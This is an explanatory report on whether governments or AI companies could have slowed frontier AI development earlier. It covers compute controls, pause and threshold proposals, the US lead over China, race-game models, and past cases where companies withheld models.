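# Whether AI Development Could Have Been Slowed Earlier

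## What it would mean for AI to have been slowed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the work of building them. General-purpose models write text, produce computer code, analyze images and do many other tasks, whereas earlier systems usually did one job. A handful of companies do most of this work. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI, lists the five largest developers in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, all American-owned. People have argued for years about whether anyone should slow these companies down. They also argue about whether governments or developers could have done so earlier, and whether they have since lost the chance.

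One common answer, the single-jurisdiction claim, is that restriction was feasible only while the United States government had authority over nearly all frontier developers. A government can give orders to companies on its own soil but has much less power over companies elsewhere. Whether the claim is right depends on what "slowing AI" means, who would have done it, and what the delay would have achieved. Any rule also has to apply at some stage of building a model, so the report covers that process first.

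### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a very large neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. Developers feed the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, rather than writing out the rules the model follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and filter enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, they refine it with human feedback and problems whose answers a computer can check. Finally, they connect it to other software, deploy it inside the company or to outside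 users, and keep monitoring and updating it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, the run took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or about 25 times as many. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

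Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI development, along with data and algorithms, and all three depend on skilled people. To compare how easily a government could act on each input, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) rates them and the finished model on four properties: whether outsiders can detect it, whether an authority can keep people from using it, whether anyone can measure it, and whether a few suppliers control it.

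| | Detectable | Excludable | Measurable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Chips are relatively easy to control because they are physical objects from a narrow supply chain. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and three firms make most of the high-speed memory. A government can count chips, spot the data centers that house them and block deliveries. The United States has tried to block deliveries to China since October 2022, but smugglers get around the rules. Epoch AI's median estimate implies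 that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025.

Algorithms are much harder to restrict. Once researchers publish a method, anyone can copy it, and Sastry and colleagues note that the US government failed in the 1970s to restrict even a single encryption algorithm, RSA. But algorithms and chips are less separate than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that better methods made large models about 3,360 times more efficient over roughly a decade, but may have made very small ones as little as 20 times more efficient. If that is right, a cap on compute would also have limited some of the benefit of new algorithms, because many of them help only in large runs.

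Copyright or privacy law could restrict the use of data, though data too are easy to copy. Rules on people conflict with civil liberties, and a state has few acceptable tools beyond visas and funding. Researchers can withhold their own labor. Protests by Google employees led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, an American defense contract. A trained model is a file of weights, which a thief can copy or a developer can publish. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it, and nobody can recall it.

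### Slowdowns, pauses, thresholds and limits on release

"Slowing AI" can mean several things. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2022) uses it to cover slower progress overall, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to particular kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. In this report, a slowdown lowers the rate at which capabilities improve, a pause stops improvement for a time, and a restriction is any enforced rule that does either.

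The growth rate of training compute gives a rough estimate of a pause's effect. At fivefold a year, the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five) in six months. A six-month pause would therefore leave the largest runs at a little under half the size they would otherwise have reached, provided that nobody caught up afterwards. Somebody probably would, at least in part, because a pause on training does not by itself stop chip production. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. A stock of unused hardware that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends is called a compute overhang.

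A ban above a compute threshold is narrower, since it forbids only training runs larger than a set number of operations. Developers can still do a great deal below the threshold. According to Lee's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025), one site could do that many in a single month. A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as methods improve. By the standard estimate, the pre-training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, so after two years a developer needs about a ninth as much. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds a factor of 16 to 60 a year for 2023 to 2025, with post-training included. Even the low end of that range would cut the requirement to 1/256 in two years. A threshold that would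 work for years under the first estimate would be nearly useless under the second unless the regulator kept lowering it.

A limit on release need not slow development. A developer that may not sell a model can still train it, use it internally and start on its successor. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on deployment alone cannot deal with the most severe risks, because thieves may take the weights and a model inside a company may have easier access to private code and data than one outside. The developer would still lose revenue and feedback from users. But the limit might slow the leading developer only a little and its followers more, because followers need access to a stronger model's outputs to train their own models on them, a method called distillation.

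Some well-known measures were not restrictions in any of these senses. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required American companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests, but it did not require them to slow down.

### What a claim about the past has to specify

The claim that someone could have slowed AI is too vague to be true or false unless it specifies an actor, a date, a measure, and the smallest change to history that would have produced that measure. Suppose President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 had required developers to obtain approval before any training run above 10^26 operations, rather than only to give notice. This would have changed one paragraph in a document that he signed anyway. One can then ask whether he had the legal power, whether his successor would have kept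 the rule, and whether it would have bound anyone, given that Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model above the threshold in February 2024. A worldwide treaty in 2020 would have required many governments to hold beliefs that few of them held, and one would also have to explain how they came to hold them. The more of the past one has to change, the less the claim describes an opportunity that anyone had.

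A window is a period when some actor had the means, the reason and enough support to slow frontier AI, and when slowing it would have had a lasting effect. A proposed date can be tested against each of these conditions.

Means are the authority to order a slowdown and some way to detect and penalize those who ignore the order. Reason is evidence of danger that was available at the time to the people who would have had to act. Support is political and commercial, and it can be missing even among people worried about AI. Grace complained in December 2022 that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing it. Effect is a delay that outlasts the measure and does some good, for instance by giving researchers time to make models safer. A delay does not count if a rival cancels it within months or if nobody uses the extra time.

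The tests draw partly on *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, which separates the knowledge needed to manage a risk from the capacity to control it. That capacity includes legal authority, administrative capacity and political support. Effect is a separate test here because a government may control every company within its borders and still change little if the work continues abroad. The single-jurisdiction claim is mainly about means and effect. Even if it were entirely right about both, there might still have been no window if the evidence or the support came too late.

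In June 2017, researchers at Google published the Transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models. Google could have kept the design as a trade secret without anyone's permission. Doing so might have slowed progress a lot, because the move to Transformers from the previous design accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures at 2023 levels of compute. The effect might also have been small, because the inventors used about as much data and compute as had been available before, and another group could have found the same design. In either case, nobody could have pointed to the paper as evidence of danger, since it was about better machine translation. Secrecy also had little support in a field that published nearly everything.

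### The Collingridge dilemma

The trouble with 2017 is one case of a general problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, when control is possible, people know too little about the harm it will do to justify restricting it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the automobile (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, and change was difficult once the harm was plain.

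A technology becomes harder to control as other things come to depend on it and as companies and users acquire an interest in keeping it. This has happened quickly in AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Such entrenchment can end the opportunity to slow AI within one country, even without foreign competitors. The single-jurisdiction claim depends on a different process, in which the ability to build frontier models spreads to places the first government cannot reach. The two processes may happen at different speeds, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

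Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep other options open. Croy objects that this advice requires the foresight Collingridge rules out, since flexibility costs money and nobody can say how much to spend on it without some idea of the harm. In his view, people can partly predict the effects of most technologies. His view also seems the better one for AI, so the question is how much evidence there was at each date and how much control remained.

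The history of other technologies is also evidence against the strictest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites civil aviation and nuclear power as risks that societies have managed well despite poor early knowledge, partly because the danger was concentrated in a limited number of facilities with competent operators. It places diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest cases. Frontier AI has features of both, since its uses spread widely but its training runs need a few very large data centers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers today, who may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

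### Timeline, 2012 to December 2026

- **2012:** Researchers in Toronto win an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on graphics chips.
- **June 2017:** Google researchers publish the Transformer.
- **2020:** OpenAI introduces GPT-3.
- **October 7, 2022:** The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, and an open letter calls for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems.
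- **October 2023:** The United States tightens its chip controls, and President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **November 2023:** Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.
- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models.
- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model, and President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
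- **April 2025:** The United States extends its chip controls to Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, and partly loosens the rules later in the year.
- **2026, to December:** Legislators, developers and campaigners put forward new proposals to restrict frontier AI.

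## The view that one government could have acted while it led

People who think one government could have slowed AI development while it led the field usually state this view in a sentence or assume it while arguing about something else. The argument below is reconstructed from several writers, none of whom gives it in full.

1. Until some date, nearly every developer able to build a frontier model answered to the United States government.
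2. That government could have made these developers obey a restriction.
3. If they had stopped, no developer elsewhere could soon have taken their place.
4. An American rule would therefore have slowed frontier AI everywhere.
5. Capable developers then emerged under another major power, China, and an American rule could no longer have this effect. Restriction is therefore no longer feasible.

Some serious AI developers were always outside the United States. *The state of AI in different countries*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, placed the top laboratories in the United States and the United Kingdom, and Chinese groups were already training large language models in 2021. The British laboratories matter little to the argument, because Google owns DeepMind, the main one, and Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), thinks regulation could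 plausibly work across close allies as well as within one country. The Chinese groups matter only if they could have reached the frontier, so the argument depends on how far behind they were and how fast they could have advanced on their own.

In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an article in Foreign Affairs, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) made the best case from the time that Chinese laboratories could not soon have caught up. Chinese researchers told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind. Chinese laboratories also relied on American hardware, and the article listed 17 Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese ones. These laboratories mostly reproduced and adjusted research from abroad, "like a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream", so they would probably have slowed down if the leaders had.

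The leader's distance ahead and the follower's dependence on its research are separate reasons to expect an American rule to hold, and each strengthens the other. If the leader stops with a lead of *L* years and the follower continues at a fraction *s* of its usual pace, the follower needs *L*/*s* years to reach the point where the leader stopped. With a two-year lead, that is two years if the follower keeps its usual pace and four if losing the leader's research halves it. With a six-month lead, the same halving gives only one year. Nobody has measured *s*, and the argument is much weaker if the follower would not have slowed.

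A single government also matters because companies say they cannot stop alone. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it argued, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that it would fall behind if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not. A rule that binds every competitor addresses this concern, but only an authority over all of them can issue one. Carlsmith considers such coordination a basic function of the state and notes that no body plays the same role between countries. He is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, though "still fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense".

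Writers in 2023 drew a more modest conclusion from all this than the single-jurisdiction claim does. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 essay in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, held that the American lead "seems large enough to take the time to set up guardrails", even if the guardrails stifled innovation. Toner, Xiao and Ding likewise wanted enforceable safety rules. None of them proposed stopping development or said that the chance to act would expire. The word "only" in the claim comes from people looking back. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), the blogger henryaj wrote "There's no way back" after the Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model close to the American ones.

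Its supporters must also say when the American lead ended, and observers disagree by at least a year and a half. Adam Thierer, an opponent of AI regulation, told a congressional committee in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 had been the "Sputnik moment" he feared. Lawfare reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought R1 was about what one should expect from a follower catching up, and that the best public Chinese model was still a generation behind. In July 2026 Gary Marcus, in *China has all but caught up*, judged Moonshot's Kimi K3 largely on a par with the best American models. *America First*, a newsletter post from the same summer that also discusses K3, begins, "There's only one country in the world that can produce a frontier model."

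The post argues that *s* may still be low. If Chinese laboratories make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models, then slowing the American models might slow the Chinese ones too, even without a treaty. Its author admits that this is speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each foreign release depends on American models. Chinese teams have also invented techniques that American laboratories now use, which suggests that they would still make some progress on their own. Still, if the post is even partly right, the arrival of capable Chinese developers did not by itself end the effect an American rule could have.

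### When the window would have been

The earliest proposed window closed before OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. henryaj argues that a small group, many of them worried about AI, worked out that language models improve predictably as developers add compute. This finding made it reasonable to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for one language model, though many colleagues doubted it would work. If the group had kept quiet, perhaps nobody else would have paid for such runs.

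henryaj concedes that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The proposal also has little to do with governments. It requires a few employees to keep a secret, and everyone else with a large computer to miss a regularity that anyone could find by training models of several sizes. That might have held for years, or for a few months.

Between 2020 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the premises about authority and distance were about as close to true as they ever were, but hardly anyone was asking for a restriction. One objection that Grace collected in December 2022 was that slowing AI would require coordination with the whole world, and that "some countries are large, scary, and hard to talk to". If the single-jurisdiction claim is right, this objection was mistaken when people made it, because an American rule could still have avoided the diplomatic problem for a few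 years. A slowdown in these years would therefore have required a different belief among the people most worried about AI, as well as a government willing to listen to them.

In 2023 and 2024, the United States led in AI while the public was paying attention to it. Congress held several hearings in the spring of 2023, and companies were asking Washington for guidance. This is the easiest period to defend as one when the government could have acted, because it requires the fewest changes to what people believed. The argument assumes that a demand for safety rules could have become a demand for limits on training, and that the lead was as long as it looked.

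There are reasons to doubt the second assumption. *Regulate or Compete?* predicted that American export controls would make it almost certain that China could not get the chips for the next generation of systems. DeepSeek released R1 about nineteen months after Toner, Xiao and Ding published their article, so two or three years was not a safe minimum if American developers carried on as before. The interval does not show how long the lead would have lasted under a restriction, because American companies published research and sold access to better models during those months, and DeepSeek could learn from both.

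### The 2026 exchange over 2023

In a Responsible Scaling Policy, a company states which safeguards it should have in place before it trains or releases models with particular dangerous capabilities. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause if the safeguards were not ready. The third version, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped devise such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, he and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued about what people worried about AI should have asked for three years earlier.

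Habryka complained that the field had chosen the wrong plan. He wrote that in 2023 one group wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already moving too fast and that they should slow it directly, for instance by limiting compute, but most of the field's talent and money went to conditional commitments, in which companies would test their models and act if the tests showed danger. Karnofsky replied that he had seen roughly no appetite for limits on the size of training runs. He suspected that Habryka believed a pause had been politically feasible in 2023 and that delay had wasted the chance, which would be "a very different read from mine on the political situation".

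Habryka denied holding that view. He had never thought it feasible to coordinate a sudden pause in 2023, and he thought a short pause would have been of little use except to make later ones more likely. He wanted gradual pressure through liability for harms, taxes on chips, compulsory audits and moratoriums on data centers. He cited the liability provisions of California's bill SB 1047, and calls by Senator Bernie Sanders and others to stop building data centers, as signs that such measures could win support. Karnofsky answered that the laws that had passed looked more like his own approach, in which companies test for dangers and adopt safeguards.

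Karnofsky and Habryka, the two men best placed to defend 2023 as a lost chance for a pause, both declined to. Their agreement on this point is more persuasive than either man's reading of the rest, because each was also defending his own record, Karnofsky as a designer of the conditional policies and Habryka as an early critic. They still disagree about whether a patient campaign for taxes and liability would have achieved anything. That depends on support within the United States, and better Chinese models would not have settled it. If Karnofsky is right, the obstacle to acting in 2023 was a lack of support in Washington rather than Chinese competition.

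### Halting at home, then negotiating

A domestic rule might only need to last until a treaty is agreed. Barnett and Scher (2025) set out this strategy in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for MIRI. Because international coordination is hard, they write, it may be easiest for the United States to halt its own developers first. The halt would buy time for negotiation, and the sacrifice involved would make it believable that the country takes the danger seriously. While the United States still led, the two sides would agree on which activities to prohibit, how to check compliance and how to respond to violations. An international halt would then replace the American one and might last for decades.

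Barnett and Scher do not think the first stage is enough on its own. They call a domestic halt "unlikely to be stable in the long term", since other countries would eventually build dangerous systems themselves. In the terms used above, *L*/*s* has to exceed the time it takes to negotiate an agreement and set up inspections. They list the length of the American lead and the time these steps would take as open questions. They say that if the lead is small or gone, the pause has to include China from the start.

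The idea is older than their report. In 2023 a commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose's essay against a pause, complained that she had treated a national pause as an end in itself, when its supporters meant it as a stopgap until stronger international rules were in place. Someone replied that the two "really seem like the same thing to me". The reply has some force, because a stopgap is a unilateral restriction until the other country signs, and if the talks fail, the leader has used up its lead without getting an agreement. Carlsmith calls the general practice "burning a lead" and notes that "you only have as much time as your lead has bought you".

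How China would react is the most uncertain part. *Please don't win the AI race*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says a credible American commitment would remove China's reason to hurry. That follows if China is racing mainly out of fear of what America will build. A government that also wants the economic and military benefits might take the opportunity to speed up.

Judged by the lead alone, the strategy would have had better odds in 2023 than in 2026, but little of the groundwork for it existed. In 2025, Barnett and Scher were still asking where the world's AI chips were and how quickly anyone could start monitoring them. An American president who halted development in 2023 would have opened talks without a tested way to verify a deal, and would have used up part of the lead developing one. This is partly why Barnett and Scher would rather build what a halt requires in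 advance. They also suggest keeping frontier development concentrated in the United States, by building data centers there and in allied democracies and by tightly controlling chips, but they warn that some ways of doing this may speed up AI.

### A lead without a reason, and work that moves abroad

One objection is that a lead is of little use if nobody yet sees the danger. This is the Collingridge dilemma applied to one country, which had the most control when there was the least evidence of harm. A supporter can answer that the lead lasted into 2023, when many experts and some legislators were worried. But worry is weaker than evidence, and clear evidence has been slow to come even when developers looked for it. Karnofsky gives the example of Anthropic, which activated stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping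 novices produce chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that developers would cross early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince governments.

This weakens the claim for 2020 to 2022 more than for 2023 and 2024. Governments sometimes restrict a technology on suspicion, and a lead makes that less risky because a mistaken pause does less harm when no rival is about to overtake. A long lead could also have given a government time for preparation that would have been useful whatever the evidence later showed, such as setting up a register of large chip clusters. But it could not have convinced a government that a long halt was justified.

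The other objection is that a domestic rule pushes the work abroad. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* warns that under an American ban on new data centers, companies could build them in the United Arab Emirates or China. Relocation is harder than that warning implies. According to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026), a LessWrong essay, a company trying to escape American control would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, and the president could block most of this with export controls and emergency economic powers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centers in the United States, so a company that moved its headquarters but kept renting those data centers would still depend on American permission.

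Readers of the essay pointed out that the same government allows chip sales to China and lets American companies build data centers in the Middle East. The author replied that profits from chip sales stay at home, while a departing company takes its profits with it. That seems right, but people are harder to keep in the country than companies. Former staff of Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral, and a long American halt would have led more staff to look for work abroad. Because they would have left without their employers' chips or model weights, they would have raised *s*, but not to one.

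The form of the rule also matters. In 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, distinguished strong limits on large training runs, which slow American developers relative to foreign ones, from measures such as incident reporting, which need not slow anyone. A third kind of rule, limiting the publication of research and the sharing of model weights, deprives followers of material to copy. A government that wanted its restriction to last would have combined this kind with a limit on training, because a limit on training alone would have left followers everything American laboratories had already published.

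### Easier then, or possible only then

The weaker form of the claim is that restriction was easier while the United States led. It was clearly easier in that fewer governments had to act. For a few years one government could have slowed nearly all frontier work, while doing the same in 2026 would involve at least two, unless *America First* is right about Chinese dependence. But political support for restriction may have been no stronger in those years. Habryka thinks support for slowing AI in 2026 is about what he expected in 2023 or slightly higher, and he never expected much. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international means of slowing development. No comparable group of insiders asked for an American restriction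 when the United States might have been able to slow development alone.

The stronger claim, that restriction was possible only while one government led, does not follow from the premises. They show at most that one government can no longer restrict development alone, and many current proposals already allow for that. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a satirical dialogue, the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause although the supporter is describing a joint American and Chinese one. American companies also still have far more capital and computing power than their Chinese peers, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2026), and this advantage would give Washington something to bargain with.

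The stronger claim also requires that the United States and China could never agree on a restriction, or never enforce one. That is a judgment about diplomacy and verification, and the location of the leading developers in 2023 does little to support it. Even henryaj, who writes that there is no way back, says the best outcome now would be a multilateral agreement to slow or pause frontier development.

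## The view that competition ruled out a slowdown at every date

Some people think there was never a chance to slow AI, even while the United States led. In their view, competition would have defeated the attempt in 2020 or 2023 just as it would in 2026. The argument has three premises:

1. If a company slows down, another company takes its place.
2. If a country slows down, another country takes its place.
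3. No society has held back a technology this valuable.

If all three are true, a slowdown changes who builds frontier AI and has little effect on when.

The most prominent person to argue along these lines is Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that declining to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He objects to a halt, but he does want developers to slow down together while safety work catches up.

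According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by a single lab would change who led the field without producing the wider deliberation that was needed. Business leaders had already made a similar argument about countries. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". Sam Altman of OpenAI warned the Senate in May 2023 that regulation could slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Mateusz quotes both remarks in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. He replies that as of early 2025 the Chinese government had shown no clear wish to race for a decisive advantage in AI, and that an American race might provoke one. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail for a different reason, which was that everyone "likes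 scientific research and technological development".

Some of the argument applies only to recent years. In an August 2025 interview, Amodei said that even his modest proposals had put him up against trillions of dollars of capital. Axios reported that by July 2026 roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI. But in 2019, Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI was unusually large. Investment on the present scale may rule out a halt now, but it cannot explain why a halt would have been impossible before that investment was made.

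### A race between two developers

The usual model of this competition is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both act selfishly than if they had cooperated. In Grace's numerical version, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to build a more powerful system or hold back. A developer that builds loses 1 unit. If only one builds, it takes 10 units from the other. She then adds the possibility that building leads to a disaster, in which both developers lose 10 units no matter who caused it. The table gives A's average result.

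| | No risk of disaster | 50% risk | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A builds, B holds back | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| A holds back, B builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If there is no risk of disaster, A should build. It gets 9 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −1 instead of −10 if B builds. B faces the same choice, so both build and each gets −1, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. If disaster is certain, A should hold back whatever B does, and Grace calls this game a "suicide race". At a 50% risk, A's best choice is to do what B does, so both might build or both might hold back, and in either case neither would gain by changing course alone.

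More generally, let *p* be the probability that building causes a disaster. If A builds alone, it gets 9 − 20*p* on average, which beats holding back only if *p* is below 45%. If B is also building, A gets −1 − 10*p* by building and −10 by holding back, so building is better until *p* reaches 90%. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 45% and a suicide race when it is above 90%. In between, each player does best by copying the other.

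These thresholds depend on invented numbers, and Grace points out that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as losing the cost of the research. If a disaster means a loss of 100 units, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. The median machine-learning researcher in a survey she cites put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%, close to that threshold. But the 90% threshold stays the same however bad the disaster is, because if B builds, A suffers the disaster whether or not it builds too. A developer that fears disaster can therefore lose its reason to race ahead of a cautious rival and still have reason to keep up with a reckless one. This may be why some executives who are sincerely alarmed about AI keep building it.

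Their choice then depends on what they expect the other side to do, and verification can change that. Suppose A and B agree to hold back, and each has a probability *q* of catching the other cheating in time to start building too. With no risk of disaster, a cheater gets 9 if nobody notices and −1 if the other side responds, or 9 − 10*q* on average. Cheating is worthwhile unless inspectors catch more than 90% of it. If there is also a 10% risk of losing 10 units in a disaster, the average becomes 7 − 9*q*, and catching 78% is enough. Players who fear a disaster can therefore rely on weaker inspection. Without any inspection, a promise to hold back changes nothing. This fits Anthropic's statement, as Quartz reports it, that labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and check on one another.

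A government can also change the payoffs directly. If it fines anyone who builds more than 9 units, two companies under its authority should both hold back even when neither fears a disaster. The prisoner's dilemma thus explains why companies may be unable to stop by themselves, but not why a government could not have stopped them. That claim rests on the argument's premise about countries, which depends on how quickly foreign developers could have caught up.

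Grace also built a model in which developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and half of the benefit of one side's safety work goes to the other. In one of her examples, an unsafe system has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the opponent puts everything into capabilities. The better choice in this case is to put everything into safety and give up any chance of finishing first, because this makes the likely winner a good deal safer. She does not think the model is very good, but it is a useful warning against assuming that one side should race because the other is racing.

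### Whether valuable technologies are inevitable

Grace answers the claim of inevitability by arguing that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Many possible machines are worthless, and nobody builds them. She argues that an AI system that would probably kill its makers belongs in this group, and that people would build it only by mistake. She also lists valuable technologies that she thinks people have slowed because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and some vaccines. How closely those cases resemble AI is a historical question, but she needs only a few of them to refute the claim that nobody has ever slowed a valuable technology.

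Small obstacles can cause long delays too. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. She suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat every pressure as irresistible, and so count a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all. This is a fair criticism of the three premises, since "another takes its place" leaves out how long the replacement takes, and development is slowed in the meantime.

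She also rejects the idea that coordination has to mean a worldwide treaty. Countries can arrive at similar rules separately because they have similar interests, and stigma can keep people out of a field without any rules. If the United States would slow down if it weren't for China, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

The penicillin example is limited evidence that AI could have been slowed. A valuable technology can go unused while nobody has shown its value, but that kind of delay ends with the first convincing demonstration. Language models were in that position for some years before ChatGPT, but have not been since. Many of Grace's other examples would also have given a country no great military or commercial advantage over its neighbors, so countries gave up little by holding back. She has good grounds for rejecting inevitability as a general law, but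 competition over AI in particular may still have been too strong for a slowdown.

### Models that companies kept back

AI companies have held back models several times, which gives some evidence on whether a rival takes the place of a company that slows. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI said people might use it to produce fake news and spam, and at first published only a small version. It released larger versions in stages and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Two computer scientists from Brown University had already published their own copy in August, which they trained by following OpenAI's description of the method.

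Others had therefore filled the gap within about six months. But OpenAI had withheld only the weights. It had published the method and went on to build a successor a hundred times larger, so the case has little to do with slowing development. OpenAI was more secretive with that successor, GPT-3, and never published its weights, although it offered outside developers paid access from June 2020. Meta, a well-funded company that could read how GPT-3 worked, did not give researchers a model of the same size until May 2022, almost two years later.

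Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, citing the need for more safety testing, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic*. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Amodei later said he had also feared setting off an arms race, and that the decision was "very commercially expensive". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the race began anyway. Anthropic launched Claude the following March, NDTV reports, at least six months after finishing it.

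Anthropic's decision to hold back an early Claude is the best example for those who believe that a rival always steps in. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, and within months the public had a chatbot from OpenAI. If releasing Claude would have caused the same rush, holding it back delayed the rush by perhaps three to five months. The delay may have been shorter, since some observers suspect, though nobody has shown, that people at OpenAI hurried because they had heard how good Claude was. Anthropic also continued to train stronger models while Claude was unavailable, so it delayed a product and not its research.

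The same is true of a case from 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic judged Mythos 5 too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly but released Fable, the version with safeguards. The company restricted what outsiders could do with the model and kept the more capable version for itself.

### A promise to pause, and two short pauses

PC Gamer reports that Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause covered both training and releasing more powerful models. The promise was in force for 29 months, and Anthropic never stopped training because of it. The company kept training even when it activated stronger protections in May 2025, so competitors had no pause to exploit.

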